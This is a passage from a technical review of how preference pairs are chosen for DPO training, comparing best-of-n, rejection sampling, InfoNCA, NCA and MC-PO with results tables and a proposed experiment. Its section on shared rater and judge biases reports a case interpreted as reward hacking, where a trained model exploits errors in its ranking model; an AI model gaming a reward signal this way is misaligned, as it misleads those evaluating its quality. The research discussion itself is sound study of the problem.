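Using best-of-n this way lets a developer concentrate comparisons on good responses without, in theory, changing what DPO learns. The theory requires a judge that chooses between responses at random, with probabilities that follow the true reward differences, but the usual recipe always makes the top-rated response the positive.

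### Negatives from the current model

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the positives fixed and sampled new negatives from the current model throughout training. They prove that when β is small, this method is nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the positives with a weak KL penalty.

At small β, the weight on every pair stays close to one half. Each negative then lowers the probability of a response the model has just produced. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over such responses because probabilities must add up to one. The effects of the negatives therefore cancel on average, leaving only the push towards the positives.

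The results are consistent with this. For UltraFeedback, DPO with fresh negatives scored 37.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, and fine-tuning on the positives scored 35.8 per cent. For Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7 per cent.

Applied to best-of-n positives, the argument gives a very different target from the one derived earlier. Suppose that training reaches a point where the learned log-ratio matches the data:

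β log(π_θ/π_ref) = log(π_n/π_θ) + constant

Solving for π_θ gives the best of m, with

m = 1 + (n − 1)/(1 + β)

For n = 8 and β = 0.1, m is 7.4, compared with 71 when the negatives come from the base policy. This calculation assumes exact ratings, continuous rewards and independent negatives. It suggests that a developer can prevent much of the amplification in DPO by refreshing the negatives during training while keeping the best-of-n positives.

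### Rejection sampling

The most direct early attempt to use the tilted policy itself is RSO, the method introduced in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023). It draws both responses from an estimate of that policy:

1. Sample 64 candidates from the base policy.
2. Estimate each candidate's reward with a ranking model that compares it with a random response.
3. Accept a candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted.
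4. Stop once eight candidates have passed, put them into pairs, and have the ranking model choose the positive in each pair.

The base policy proposes a response with probability π_ref, and the response is accepted with a probability proportional to exp(r/λ). The accepted responses therefore follow the tilted policy if the supply of candidates is unlimited, but only approximately if there are 64. For example, with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and λ = 1, the initial chances of acceptance are 100, 37, 14 and 5 per cent.

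As λ approaches zero, only the best remaining candidate can pass, so the method keeps the top eight of 64. The paper points out that researchers at Anthropic and Meta had already used this top-k selection, which they called rejection sampling. Keeping only one response gives the best of n. At very high λ, every candidate passes.

The experiments used T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, and a ranking model with 11 billion. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogue data. The table compares DPO on three kinds of pairs: existing human-labelled pairs, pairs sampled from the base policy, and pairs from rejection sampling with λ = 0.5. The two automatic columns show win rates against a reference text. The last column shows how often people chose each model's answer as the best of three.

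| Task and pairs | Ranking model | PaLM 2-L as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, existing pairs | 84.4% | 67.7% | 21% |
| Summaries, base policy | 88.6% | 69.0% | 10% |
| Summaries, rejection sampling | 92.4% | 71.9% | 48% |
| Dialogue, existing pairs | 51.6% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Dialogue, base policy | 85.1% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Dialogue, rejection sampling | 86.9% | 41.0% | 31% |

Rejection sampling did best in every column. It makes both the positive and the negative better on average. Neither rejection sampling nor the base-policy method pairs the best of n with an ordinary response, so comparing them does not show that a random draw is better than the maximum.

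A separate test on the summaries compared λ values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and the ranking model rated the results at 0.5 highest. Because λ = 0 is a form of top-k selection, this is some evidence for softer selection. But at λ = 0, both responses in each pair come from the top eight of 64. If rewards are Gaussian, the average difference within a pair falls to about 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for two random responses. This smaller difference could explain the worse result, since Xiao and colleagues also found that pairs of similar quality worked poorly.

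*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* also tested knockout tournaments, which include more comparisons between strong responses. With 64 samples from the base policy, this raised the score given by PaLM 2-L from 68.8 to 71.1 per cent. With eight samples, whether from the base policy or from rejection sampling, that score hardly changed, although the ranking model's score rose by one to two points in both cases.

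The paper also reports fine-tuning the model on top-rated responses alone, a method called RAFT. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, this model's summaries had a win rate of 53.8 per cent, compared with 69.0 per cent for DPO on base-policy pairs. This fits the theory that DPO with fixed negatives moves the model further than fine-tuning on the positives does, but the training methods also differ in other ways.

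### Soft weights for every response

InfoNCA avoids choosing a single positive. For K responses with ratings sᵢ, *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* defines the loss as

loss = −Σᵢ wᵢ log [exp(r_θ(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r_θ(x, yⱼ))], where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/λ)

The derivation starts from the classification task described earlier, in which one response comes from the tilted policy. It then replaces that draw with a weighted average over base-policy responses. The correct weight is proportional to exp(s/λ)/Z(x), and the batch provides an estimate of Z(x). With two responses and λ near zero, the better one gets all the weight and the loss becomes the DPO loss.

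If the ratings are exact and λ is above zero, the loss is lowest when the learned rewards equal s/λ plus a constant. This holds for any number of responses, so the trained model is the tilted policy at temperature λβ. Soft weights therefore keep the reward gaps between responses in the same batch finite, even without noise in the ratings.

The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which contains four responses to each prompt with ratings from GPT-4. The standard DPO baseline pairs the top-rated response with one of the other three, chosen at random. A second baseline pairs the top-rated response with each of the other three, and a third uses all six possible pairs.

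| Method | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval | Win rate against standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO, top response with each other response | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

InfoNCA beats standard DPO on all three measures, but it also learns from all four responses. A fairer comparison is with the version of DPO that also uses all four, by pairing the top response with each of the others. InfoNCA scores higher than this version on MT-Bench and slightly higher on AlpacaEval, but its win rate against standard DPO is slightly lower. It is unclear from these results whether soft weights are better than a single top-rated positive.

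NCA uses the same weights but treats each response separately. Its loss raises the learned reward of a response in proportion to wᵢ and lowers that of every response in proportion to 1/K. With ratings of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and λ = 1, the best response's reward rises at the start of training, the reward of the response rated 1 barely changes because its weight of 0.24 is close to 1/4, and the other two rewards fall.

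InfoNCA starts with the same balance but, like DPO, can later make even the best response less likely. The paper reports that NCA prevents this. With only pairs available, NCA also outperformed DPO on mathematics and coding.

### Different ways of choosing the negative

The experiments on MC-PO vary the negative while choosing the positive the same way each time. For two models, Chen and colleagues used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses from different language models for each prompt. The top-ranked response is always the positive, and MC-PO draws the negative at random from the rest, favouring responses whose probability has risen most relative to the base policy.

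Chen and colleagues explain in the 2025 preprint that they removed the second-ranked response to reduce noise in the pairs. The ranking of the top two is the most likely to be wrong. In the earlier Gaussian example, where noise and quality have equal variance, the top-ranked of seven responses is actually worse than the second-ranked about 35 per cent of the time. Removing the second-ranked response avoids these uncertain pairs but discards information about small differences in quality.

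The table shows win rates with Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 as the judge, averaged over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | DPO with a random negative | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1% | 30.9% |
| Mistral-7B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 42.0% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 60.3% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2% | 66.9% |
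| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 75.9% | 76.7% |

The large gains for the Mistral model are uncertain, because its DPO results had standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.9 points across runs. The gains were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned from its own responses, the setup closest to the best-of-n recipe. Chen and colleagues suggest that these responses were too similar for the choice of negative to matter much.

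Their further tests also changed only the negative sample. Always choosing the lowest-weight candidate gave poor and variable results, while always choosing the highest-weight one did better but not as well as MC-PO's random draw. Removing more of the highly ranked responses from the candidates lowered the scores for both MC-PO and the highest-weight rule.

In one experiment, the researchers deliberately added noise by swapping two tokens in each positive and including the altered copies among the possible negatives. A model trained with only these near-copies as negatives won 1.1 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.6 per cent for DPO with a random negative and 29.0 per cent for MC-PO. Because the noise was in the text of the responses rather than their ratings, these results don't test the claim that random rating errors can make the best of n a better substitute for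 the tilted policy.

The preprint's online version scored 72.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 77.7 per cent on Arena-Hard. Online DPO, which again differs only in using a random negative, also scored 72.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 but 73.3 per cent on Arena-Hard.

### Shared biases between raters and judges

A model trained on one AI system's preferences can score well when judged by another because both systems rate the same style highly. This problem could affect many of these experiments.

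| Work | Main source of ratings or rankings | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | ArmoRM | AI judge, corrected for length |
| Pan and colleagues | Skywork reward model | AI judge, corrected for length, and tests with known answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Skywork reward model | Distribution of rewards and pairwise win rates |
| *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* | T5-XXL ranking model | The same ranking model, two PaLM 2 models and people |
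| *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* | GPT-4 | Mostly GPT-4 |
| Chen and colleagues, own responses | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 |

The human results for RSO show that automatic scores can mislead. On summaries, both the ranking model and PaLM 2-L rated DPO on base-policy pairs above DPO on existing pairs. People, however, chose the model trained on base-policy pairs only half as often as the one trained on existing pairs. A third automatic rater agreed with the other two, but it was trained on the same preference data as the ranking model.

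The same paper found that training with one alternative to the DPO loss raised the summaries' scores from the ranking model but lowered their scores from PaLM 2-L. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the trained model had learned to exploit errors in the ranking model.

Pan and colleagues' results also differ by type of test. On UltraFeedback, better positives added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.1 on GSM8K. The larger gain may still be real, because conversation and arithmetic are different skills. But an AI judge that favoured the same kinds of responses as the reward model would produce the same pattern.

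Correcting for length removes only one of the preferences that the judge and the rater share. Both may still favour the same formatting, tone or flattery. Using a judge from a different model family, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### An experiment on the positive alone

A direct test of the approximation would keep the prompts, the negatives, β and the number of training steps fixed and change only how the positive is drawn. One group of models would train on the best of eight responses, and another on softmax draws at a known λ. The negatives would be fresh samples from the base policy, so that the formulas for independent pairs apply.

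The positives in the two groups should also have the same average reward. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from one group having better training examples. For Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1, matching the averages requires λ = 0.70. Soft best of n would need a batch much larger than eight to get close to that policy, but this requires only extra sampling.

Researchers could use a trusted reward model in place of true reward, as Gao and colleagues did in their work on over-optimisation, and add known errors to its ratings before choosing the best of eight responses. Adding independent Gumbel noise would test the benefit of random errors. Adding a fixed bonus for one style of response, adjusted to give the same error variance, would test the harm from systematic errors.

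For β = 0.1, the theory predicts that positives chosen with exact ratings will move the model towards the best of 71, while softmax draws at λ = 0.70 will move it towards a tilted policy at λ = 0.07. Comparing the trained models' reward distributions at several points during training would show whether they move in these directions, and whether training stops long before the difference matters. People, or a judge independent of the original ratings, could check whether the differences in reward correspond to better answers.
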